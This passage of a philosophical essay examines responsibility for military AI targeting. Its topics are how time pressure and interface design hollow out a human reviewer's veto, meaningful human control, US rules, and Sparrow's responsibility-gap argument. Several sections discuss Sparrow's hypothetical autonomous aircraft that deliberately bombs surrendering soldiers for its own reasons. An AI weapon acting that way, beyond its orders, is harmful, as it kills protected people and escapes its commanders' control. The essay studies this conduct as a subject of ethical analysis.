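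Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, studied disobedience in 53 Belgian officer cadets. In each of two brain-scanner runs, an experimenter ordered the cadet to shock someone on 80 of 120 trials. (The "victim" was working with the researchers, and the cadets did not know that the shocks were painless.) Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to give a shock. Yet the cadets' time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. The statistical support is weak, but if the measure tracked freedom, this result would mean that the cadets were less free when disobeying than when obeying.

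The sense of agency may still affect what people do. Cadets whose estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency tended to refuse orders more often, although the correlation does not show which caused the other. If an army's training weakens that sense and so makes refusal harder, the people who designed the training share the blame for what its soldiers later do. The 2016 paper likewise states that its findings do not legitimise a Nuremberg-style defence, and suggests that the law could pay more attention to those who give the orders.

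In Tricoche and colleagues' pilot studies, nobody disobeyed, because participants thought that refusing would spoil the experiment. They were just as able to press the other button as later participants were, but the researchers only began telling people after the pilots that they did not have to follow the instructions.

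## Whether the human in the loop has a real choice

An operator who approves targets on a screen seldom faces anything like the threat that Erdemović faced, and her screen normally has a button for saying no. Whether that button gives her a real choice depends on how other people have set up her job. She needs four things:

- Power to refuse: if she rejects a target, the strike does not go ahead.
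- Time: she has long enough to examine the evidence.
- Usable alternatives: she can do something other than approve or reject, such as ask for another look.
- No penalty: refusing in good faith does not damage her career or her standing.

### Testing the four conditions

Suppose a decision-support system identifies a garage as a rocket store and proposes striking it. The file contains an hour of drone video. In the fortieth minute, six children with school bags climb an outside staircase, because a teacher gives lessons on the floor above. The operator has half an hour, enough to watch the whole video at double speed. Her rejection would be final, she can ask for another drone pass or a strike after dark, and her commander treats rejections as a normal part of the work. She watches ten minutes, gets bored and approves the strike, which kills the children. She had a real choice, and she is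 as much to blame as the pilot who spent her reading time on her phone.

In a variant of this case, the "reject" button also sends the file to the weapon, but she doesn't know this and approves as carelessly as before. She could not have saved the children, but the faulty button does not excuse her, because it played no part in what she did. In this she resembles Frankfurt's private with the idle device in his brain. If she knows about the fault, she can still refuse to press either button and report it, but she can't stop the strike. A veto is supposed to protect the people in the building and make somebody answerable for the strike. The faulty button defeats the first purpose but not necessarily the second, so an army could have someone to blame for every strike and still have no safeguard.

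If the reject button works but the operator has only 90 seconds, she will not reach the fortieth minute of the file. She can still reject the target, so nobody is forcing her to kill, but she cannot tell this garage from a real rocket store. If nothing urgent depends on the strike, her lack of time to check is a reason to refuse, and an operator who approves such files all night can be blamed for the risk she takes. But if the garage may hold rockets aimed at a town, refusing could also lead to deaths. She then has to guess, and the people who gave her only 90 seconds are to blame for that.

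Airwars describes a similar situation in its fictional attack. An automatic translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The software links the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to class him as an enemy fighter. Because the threat now counts as imminent, the analyst has only three minutes to review Christo's posts, contacts and movements. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating, and command quickly signs off. The duty translator was unavailable, so nobody had checked the software's translation that led to the three-minute limit. The story can't show how often this happens, but an army could prevent it by requiring a person to confirm the message before any emergency deadline applies.

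Having only two buttons, approve and reject, matters less when the evidence is clear. An operator who sees the children should reject the target, even if she would have preferred another option. The limit matters more when she sees six small figures who could be children or men crouching under a load, because she cannot ask for another drone pass to settle it. It also matters because rejecting the garage leaves the rockets intact, when a strike after dark might have destroyed them and hurt nobody. Whoever designed the screen chose to leave out these options, so an operator who is cautious has to give up more than necessary.

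Finally, suppose that her commander displays every operator's rejection rate on the wall and transfers anyone who goes above 5 per cent. She sees the children but approves the strike because she is already at the limit. Her excuse is no better than that of the policemen at Józefów, since a transfer is trivial compared with six lives. The penalty will do the most harm in doubtful cases, where operators can honestly tell themselves that the figures were probably men. It need not be official. If an inquiry follows whenever a rejected target later fires a rocket, but not when an approved target turns out to be a family home, operators will soon learn that wrongly approving a strike is safer for them than wrongly rejecting one.

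None of these changes excuses an operator who sees the children and approves the strike anyway, but they affect how often operators will see the children and how many doubtful files they will approve.

### A thousand targets in a day

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to measure. If the software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 reviewers who are on duty throughout and divide the targets among themselves have 28.8 minutes for each one. A single reviewer would have about 86 seconds. At double speed, each of the 20 reviewers could watch nearly all of the garage video, while the single reviewer would see less than three minutes of it.

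Even 28.8 minutes per target is optimistic. Keeping 20 desks occupied day and night takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If meals, breaks and handovers take up a quarter of each shift, the time per target falls to 21.6 minutes, and if two people must also check every file separately, it falls to 10.8. Targets could also arrive in bursts. If 300 come in within two hours, 20 reviewers who take no breaks have only eight minutes for each. The American corps that Kahn and colleagues describe had only 20 people in its targeting cell. If they worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing but review, ten would be on duty at a time, with about 14 minutes per target.

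Reviewers do not have to spend the same time on every file, though. Suppose 900 of the targets are isolated launch sites in a desert that take ten minutes each to review. That leaves 19,800 minutes for the other 100, or more than three hours each. Sorting the files well can therefore help as much as hiring more staff. But if the software does the sorting, a school that it mistakes for a launch site will get only ten minutes of review.

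The reviewer cannot hire more reviewers or decide how many buildings the army will bomb tomorrow, but her commander can usually do at least one of these. If he demands 1,000 strikes a day, he would need 42 reviewers on duty around the clock to give every target a full hour. With only one on duty, he could give an hour each to 24 targets a day. He can work this out before the first target arrives for review. If he still demands 1,000 strikes a day with one reviewer, he has in effect decided to strike most of the targets without a review, and he should answer for the mistakes that a review would have caught. If headquarters refused him the staff, it shares the responsibility, but he could still have slowed down unless headquarters also ordered the pace.

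The reviewer has some responsibility too, because she knows how little time she has for each file. She can take as long as each file needs and let the queue grow. The commander must then provide more reviewers, accept fewer strikes, or openly order strikes that nobody has reviewed. But she can realistically do this only if he will not punish her for being slow.

### Tracking and tracing

The standard that a real veto should meet is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 stated it as the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. But the principle left unclear what an engineer or a commander had to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough,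 since a person there may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

Their account builds on guidance control, which requires a person to act from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. They treat the weapon as part of that mechanism, as if the commander's decision-making extended through the software to the missile. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and the ownership requirement into one they call tracing.

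Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On that theory, a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it in other situations where it was true. A weapon system tracks the presence of children if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report children when they are there and not when they aren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. The program gave good results at first, but failed when it was shown a husky in snow.

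The system must also track the moral reasons of the people using it. If they would call off the strike on learning about the children, the software, screens and staff together must be able to call it off. An operator with 86 seconds and an hour of video is part of a system that fails this test, even if she is conscientious.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system must track. A system can be under meaningful human control without following its operator's reasons, provided it follows those of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. They discuss a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They think the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons. This fits awkwardly with their definition, which refers to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances".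 If those are the reasons that ought to count, the weapon should fail the condition, but if they are just the reasons of whoever deployed it, a system that carries out a massacre as its user intended would meet the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be acceptable. That is a good answer for deciding who is responsible, because the commander plainly is. It is less helpful to people drafting a treaty to protect civilians, who would have to add the laws of war separately. It also means that a well-controlled system can have an operator in the loop who controls very little.

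Tracing, which linked the bombing of the clinic to the pilot's skipped check, normally concerns one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to a chain of people. They require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. They compare this to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before he flies, he ought to check that the system will let him do what he should in an emergency, and its designers ought to make such a check possible.

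They also use the philosopher Frances Kamm's reading of an example in which a captain tells a visitor called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Kamm thinks responsibility traces back to the captain, because he created the choice. An operator who can only gamble on a blurred image or let the rockets go is in a milder version of Jim's position. Responsibility for her choice traces back to whoever denied her another drone pass.

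The objection to tracing concerns its second requirement, that a person understand their own moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a weapon may be outside human control if its commanders, through lack of training or experience, do not see its actions as their own. A commander could then weaken the case against himself by never thinking about his responsibility. "In a position to understand" is a better standard, because a commander who never asks what his weapon can do could usually have found out. Another difficulty is that only one person needs to meet the requirements. If the chief engineer understands the weapon perfectly and knows that people may blame her, the system can satisfy the tracing condition even if nobody carrying out the strikes understands it.

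People also disagree about whether tracking and tracing require a human in the loop at all. Peter Asaro and some other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. They cite questions that the lawyer Dan Saxon thinks a general must answer before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether his staff could switch it off immediately. Requiring a general to consider all this does not ensure that he can, and the same is true of requiring an operator to review 1,000 files.

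### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may get most of the blame despite having had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. But blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than people. Elish's main cases are civilian accidents.

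In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

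In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The plane crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but those on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

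These cases do not show that operators are innocent. Elish accepts that the plant operators' actions helped to cause the accident and made it worse, and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She argues that other people had at least as much control and that press coverage largely ignored them. A few well-known accidents, mostly seen through American news reports, can't show how often this happens, let alone how often in war.

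Finding more people to blame does not by itself reduce the operator's blame, any more than adding soldiers to a firing squad excuses the first soldier. Only something about her own situation, such as a false reading or a lack of time, can excuse her. Blaming others is easily confused with excusing the operator because the same fact often supports both. The missing water gauge at Three Mile Island, for example, partly excuses the operators and also counts against the people who designed the control room.

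One way to separate the operator's fault from the fault of those who set up the task is to imagine a conscientious, well-trained person in the operator's seat. If she too would have missed the children in the garage video because she had only 86 seconds, watching more carefully could not have saved them, and the main fault lies with whoever set the pace. If she had half an hour and would therefore have seen them, the real operator is to blame for missing them, however badly the screen was designed. The imagined person should be conscientious rather than typical, since the typical policeman at Józefów took part in the shooting.

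Elish also describes how a system's rules can make the human look like the only part that failed. Under the American certification rules she discusses, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the pilot then can't cope. An army could similarly certify targeting software on the condition that a person approves every strike. Any mistake would then officially be a failure of review. Even an operator who deserves some blame can be wrongly singled out under such a system, because she alone would be held responsible whatever caused the mistake.

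The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiation machine mostly escaped unfair blame. They could not see that it had malfunctioned, and Elish points out that the press reported the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, when people know who was operating the machine but few know what went wrong.

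### What current rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The update kept the directive's central aim, which DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, describes as ensuring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It therefore does not require a human in the loop. According to a summary by the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026), it does require procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, let people stop their use and resist enemy manipulation.

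Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on artificial intelligence "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That may overstate the memo's effect, because the directive itself seems to have remained in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to be public.

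The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might emphasise. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, and also for testing and systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps so could someone who fixed the software after a bad strike. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to complain that America's competitors neglect it. A week later, Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians, including from targeting recommendations made by decision-support systems.

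Members of Congress have tried to make human judgement a legal requirement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what those levels are. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a bill that three members of the House introduced in July. The bill would stop AI-enabled weapons from deliberately killing anyone unless people properly supervise the strike "or a human decision-maker" is in the loop. It would also require appropriate human judgement. Without that requirement, an operator with 86 seconds could satisfy the bill just by being in the loop, because the word "or" makes supervision optional.

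Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They apparently spoke at that afternoon's hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university. It lists none of them as a serving commander or operator, and their warning is a judgement rather than a measurement. But the warning is correct as a point of logic, since the garage strike had human approval in every version.

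International rules are still under discussion. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A year later, a group of government experts in Geneva was discussing a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called that structure a valuable framework.

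Rules for autonomous weapons may not cover weapons whose operator approves the software's proposals. If a weapon needs her approval, it is not autonomous in the usual sense, however little time she has to decide. An army could therefore avoid strict rules on autonomous weapons by adding one overworked reviewer.

A more useful rule would specify some of what a real veto needs: a minimum time for each file, a maximum number of files per shift, a way to ask for more evidence, and a record of what happened to people who refused. Inspectors could check these against computer logs and personnel files, which is hard to do with a word like "appropriate". A fixed minimum time could apply to targets like the garage, which will usually still be there the next day, but not to a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile.

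## The argument that sometimes nobody is responsible

If a person must approve each strike, the army can name who approved it, even if it has only one overworked reviewer. An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone's approval, and some philosophers think that nobody may then be responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known argument for this view in *Killer Robots* and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

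### Machines that keep learning

The term "responsibility gap" is slightly older than Sparrow's argument. Andreas Matthias introduced it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which the philosopher John Danaher has called "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023). Sparrow does not cite the article, so he may have reached his view independently.

Matthias thinks that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts (the awareness condition) and choosing freely between alternatives (the freedom condition). The maker of an ordinary product gives the user control by explaining in the instructions what it will do. A user who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

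A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because its maker cannot describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines lifts that learn by trial and error where people will need them. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it could not have predicted this delay, and the system cannot learn without making mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible for the delay.

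This reasoning is less persuasive for weapons than for lifts. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot guarantee that a machine won't err, but the awareness condition doesn't require a guarantee. An officer who knows that a tenth of the names on her list are wrong can foresee wrongful deaths. Matthias also concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. That may not satisfy the executive, but if a weapon bombs a wedding, people will want somebody to answer for precisely the decision to sell or use it despite a known error rate.

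Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must adapt its moral practices and laws. But Sparrow thinks armies must not use them.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be costly or because their deaths would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly face one here runs as follows, with the condition that each step relies on:

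1. An army fights justly only if, for each death it causes, there is somebody whom others can justly hold responsible. (This is a moral claim about war and relies on none of the three conditions.)
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself. (Causal.)
3. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for choices that they could neither control nor predict. (Causal and awareness.)
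4. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible, because his orders influenced the weapon's choices but did not determine them. (Causal, in the strong sense that includes control.)
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it. (None of the three.)
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

The freedom condition matters only indirectly. Nobody forces the programmers or the commander to act, but Sparrow thinks the weapon may have enough freedom of its own to relieve them of responsibility.

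Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He says that if no one accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Courts also need somebody to prosecute, or the rules of war would have little effect. Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for an occasional accident, and objects only to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

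The requirement that there be someone to hold responsible is attractive but probably not absolute. Suppose villagers could choose which of two weapons the enemy will use nearby. The first will probably kill ten of them, with an officer responsible for every death, and the second will probably kill two, with nobody responsible. They would surely choose the second. This suggests that having someone to hold responsible is one consideration among several, though it does not refute Sparrow, since an army can still wrong people while killing fewer of them.

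### Whether the weapon's choices relieve the commander

Armed forces usually say that the commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, just as he is when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007. But he thinks it is an odd way to treat "smart" weapons, because people buy them for being more reliable than artillery. He infers that their autonomy must involve real choice, not just unpredictability, and that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

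This argument relies on the general principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. The sniper who obeys an order to shoot is a counterexample, and Sparrow admits in a note that the principle is an oversimplification. He could compare the commander in his example to the one whose guard kills a prisoner out of hatred, since nobody ordered the aircraft to attack surrendering men. But the guard is culpable, and Sparrow denies that the machine is.

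Sparrow needs an agent free enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not free enough to be responsible itself, and his example is a child soldier. He writes that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, find this unbelievable. They hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants responsible for what the group's child soldiers did, because people who give a dangerous job to someone unfit to do it are responsible for the results, as they would be if they gave a learner driver the keys and let her drive off alone.

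Simpson and Müller think a responsibility gap can exist in civilian life. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. If their parents could not have foreseen this, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to fight, whereas a weapon is always sent out by somebody. This difference seems decisive, and it makes Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers count against his own argument.

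The programmers are in a similar position. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home, but unlike parents, programmers choose everything the weapon learns from and sell it to an air force. They can also stop it from learning after delivery. Sparrow considers the candidates separately, but several of them may be responsible together. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels.

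Recent writers have mostly developed the question of the commander's responsibility. Wood (2026) directly challenges Sparrow's fourth step with the example of a learning thermostat, which adapts in ways its owner cannot predict yet stays under his control. The comparison works best for weapons with narrow aims. A thermostat cannot develop an aim such as getting rid of troublesome prisoners, and a commander who limits where a weapon may go does not limit what it might count as a reason to kill. But if he knows that it can form such aims, sending it out is reckless. Filler (2026) traces any responsibility gap to institutions that authorise weapons they don't understand, which explains why this kind of recklessness is so often a decision by headquarters rather than by one officer.

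### The machine as a candidate

Suppose the software in Sparrow's aircraft identified the men as surrendering and released the bomb anyway. The machine helped to cause their deaths, so it meets the causal condition, as a faulty brake would.

Awareness is harder to judge. The software represented the men as surrendering, predicted that the bomb would kill them and used both pieces of information. The machine was aware if awareness requires nothing more, but this is much more doubtful if awareness also requires some understanding of what it means for a person to die.

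The result is also mixed for freedom, if freedom means guidance control. An aircraft that would have held its fire on seeing a red cross responds to something that is a moral reason for us, but perhaps only because its designers rewarded it for avoiding that symbol. It also has not made its decision-making mechanism its own, because it has not come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame.

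So a sophisticated weapon might come closer to passing the three-part test than one would expect, and a child soldier comes closer still. A lack of moral capacity exempts the child, and it is also the best ground for excluding the weapon.

Sparrow excludes the robot because holding someone responsible means treating her as a fit target of blame and, where appropriate, punishment, and he thinks punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way we would regret if it turned out to be innocent. If a robot could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare soldiers.

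Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, takes the possibility of blaming robots more seriously. He introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of action, interaction and decision that something is capable of on its own. A landmine needs no human help, but it can do only one thing, so it has very little autonomous power. A robot that patrols a town and identifies people has much more. Hellström predicts that the more autonomous power robots have, the more people will tend to hold them responsible. He warns that this tendency does not show that robots really are responsible, but suggests that punishing a robot might make sense if it learned from praise and blame.

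The philosopher Zac Cogley develops this suggestion in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He describes a future robot with "machine guilt". It would represent an action as wrong, register how serious the wrong was, and change its later behaviour as a result, but it would feel no pain. Cogley thinks that such a robot would deserve blame within the domain it was trained for, and that disabling it could serve many of the purposes of punishing a person, such as expressing condemnation, restoring trust and preventing similar acts. If we insist that it must also suffer, he says, we should ask whether we just enjoy hurting wrongdoers.

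That last question is a fair challenge to Sparrow, but machine guilt seems too easy to produce. An email filter that is set to count losing an important message as a worse mistake than admitting junk, and that adjusts when users complain, already has something like it, yet nobody thinks the filter deserves blame. Cogley also concedes that designers might build robots that correct themselves as soon as somebody tells them they were wrong, in which case punishment would serve no purpose. The 2025 chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is closer to the truth in treating blame as pointless when its target cannot feel it. Even if blaming the robot had some point, relatives of the dead would still want to know who sent it.

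### How reliable the weapon must be

Simpson and Müller deny that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, but they accept that nobody may be to blame for some wrongful deaths. They start with ordinary engineering. Suppose a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge. If the money needed to make the bridge stronger would have done more good elsewhere, the resulting deaths are nobody's fault. Or suppose a malaria drug causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, which is an acceptable rate. If a patient hallucinates, the company is responsible and may owe him compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

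They apply the same reasoning to a weapon that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Regulators must set a standard of reliability, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails to do her part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does her part, nobody is to blame for the errors that remain, provided that the weapon puts non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would and that the risk is as low as technology can feasibly make it.

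The obvious complaint is that civilians did not agree to this risk, and that the army is protecting its own soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller answer with imaginary policies under which each of 20 million people faces a one in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
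| Some people lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

One policy saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it seems unfair because it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Another policy reduces some people's risk more than others' but makes everybody safer. Simpson and Müller think a sufficiently reliable weapon is like this second policy, because it removes the danger to one side's soldiers and also reduces the danger to the other side's civilians.

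Whether it does so depends on the number of attacks as well as the accuracy of each one. Suppose human crews kill three civilians per 100 attacks and make 1,000 attacks, killing 30. Robots kill only two per 100, but because they are cheap and risk no pilots, the army makes 2,000 attacks with them and kills 40. Civilians are worse off even though the robots are more accurate. Simpson and Müller's condition rules this out if we apply it to the whole campaign. No firing-range test could establish that the weapon meets the condition.

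Cogley objects that their reasoning would excuse too much. If a better-trained battalion kills fewer civilians than its predecessor, and one of its soldiers then murders a prisoner, the battalion's good record does not settle whether she is to blame. He is right about the soldier, but she is a moral agent, unlike the weapon. Once we have established that the regulators, engineers and commander all did what they should, nobody else could be to blame despite the weapon's good record.

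If a person with enough time would catch many of the weapon's errors, an army that leaves her out has not met the requirement to reduce risk as far as is feasible. To justify leaving her out, it would have to show that her delays and mistakes would endanger civilians more than her checks would protect them.

### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes Sparrow's fourth step by defining control. He says a commander controls an outcome if the commander could give some order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he did not.

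Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it destroys a particular truck. In slightly different circumstances, it would have attacked another truck or none. By Himmelreich's definition, the commander did not control whether this truck was destroyed. But he did control whether the region contained a drone that might destroy something, because no drone would have been there without his order. Himmelreich thinks that control over this risk is enough for responsibility.

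Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. The commander, unlike the killer, may mean well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader has to explain his decision and perhaps apologise, but he is not to blame if the risk was reasonable.

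Himmelreich may concede too much to Sparrow. He says the commander is responsible for taking a risk rather than for the destruction of this truck. But we naturally say that the killer is responsible for the death of the person the machine happened to select, and Himmelreich tries to explain how that can be true. A simpler explanation is that being responsible for a death requires contributing to it but does not require controlling which person dies. The commander contributed to the deaths of the people in the truck, and he could foresee deaths of that kind.

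Himmelreich concentrates on control and treats awareness as a separate requirement, so a lack of awareness could still excuse the commander. If the aircraft had never attacked surrendering soldiers in years of good tests, and he had no reason to doubt those tests, he could not have foreseen what it did. But then he is in much the same position as the driver whose brakes failed.

### Accepting blame in advance

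Some philosophers would fill the gap by agreement. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, for example, propose that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". The people who design or use the weapon accept moral responsibility for whatever it does, hoping it will work as intended but knowing it may not. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit can be justified for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so they agree with Sparrow that armies should not use autonomous weapons to kill.

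Under these proposals, responsibility does not depend only on what a person controlled or foresaw. This is clearly right for some kinds of responsibility. A father who guarantees his daughter's loan must pay if she cannot, even though he had nothing to do with her business failing. Similarly, a general who signs for a weapon may have to resign, apologise or face the victims' families if it goes wrong.

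But the father is not to blame for the failure of the business, and the general is not to blame for the deaths just because he signed. Imagine two generals who read the same excellent test results and send out identical weapons. Only one has signed a declaration accepting responsibility. Both weapons fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. The general who signed was more willing to answer for what happened. We might admire him for that, and it would be strange to think it makes him a worse person or more deserving of resentment.

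Signing can still affect blame in other ways. A general who must sign has a strong reason to read the test results, and once he has read them, he cannot plead ignorance of the risks they describe. He also acquires a duty to answer for what happens, and he is to blame if he later refuses. Signing without reading anything is itself a fault. In each case, he deserves blame for something he did or knew, not just because he agreed to accept it.

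A volunteer may also shield the guilty. Suppose an engineer falsified the test results. The public can punish the general who signed, so people might not look any further and the engineer might escape blame.

### Responsibility as something people negotiate

The arguments so far apply a test to decide whether anyone is responsible. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman (2013) instead argues that whether people are responsible for what robots do, and to what extent, is the outcome of continuing negotiations among those involved. They negotiate what the technology should do and how to interpret and assign responsibility. Her main example is the introduction of drones in the US armed forces.

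Her approach explains well how jobs create responsibility. Suppose an air force buys an autonomous weapon that relies on a map of protected buildings. At first nobody has the job of updating the map. The manufacturer later agrees to supply a monthly update, and a squadron officer agrees to check it before each mission. If the officer skips the check and the weapon hits a new hospital, she is to blame. Before the agreement, she might not have been, because she had no reason to think the map was her concern. On this view, a responsibility gap often exists because nobody has assigned the relevant job, and the remedy is to assign it.

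But people do not negotiate as equals. A manufacturer with good lawyers might insist on a contract that makes the operator responsible for every error, even though its screen gives her four seconds and no way to check. The contract would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If responsibility were whatever people negotiated, we could not say that the contract blamed the wrong person.

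Noorman does not have to accept that conclusion, since people can negotiate well or badly, and one practice can be criticized by the standards of others. But those standards will look a lot like the three conditions. The complaint about the contract, for example, is that the operator could not have known that the target was wrong. Practices seem to determine who has which duties and what each person can find out, while the test determines whether it is fair to blame them given what they could find out. An army can change who will be able to foresee future deaths, but it cannot decide after a death that somebody foresaw it.

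### Whom people actually blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested how people react to a case like Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and analysed the answers of 307, after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an autonomous system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

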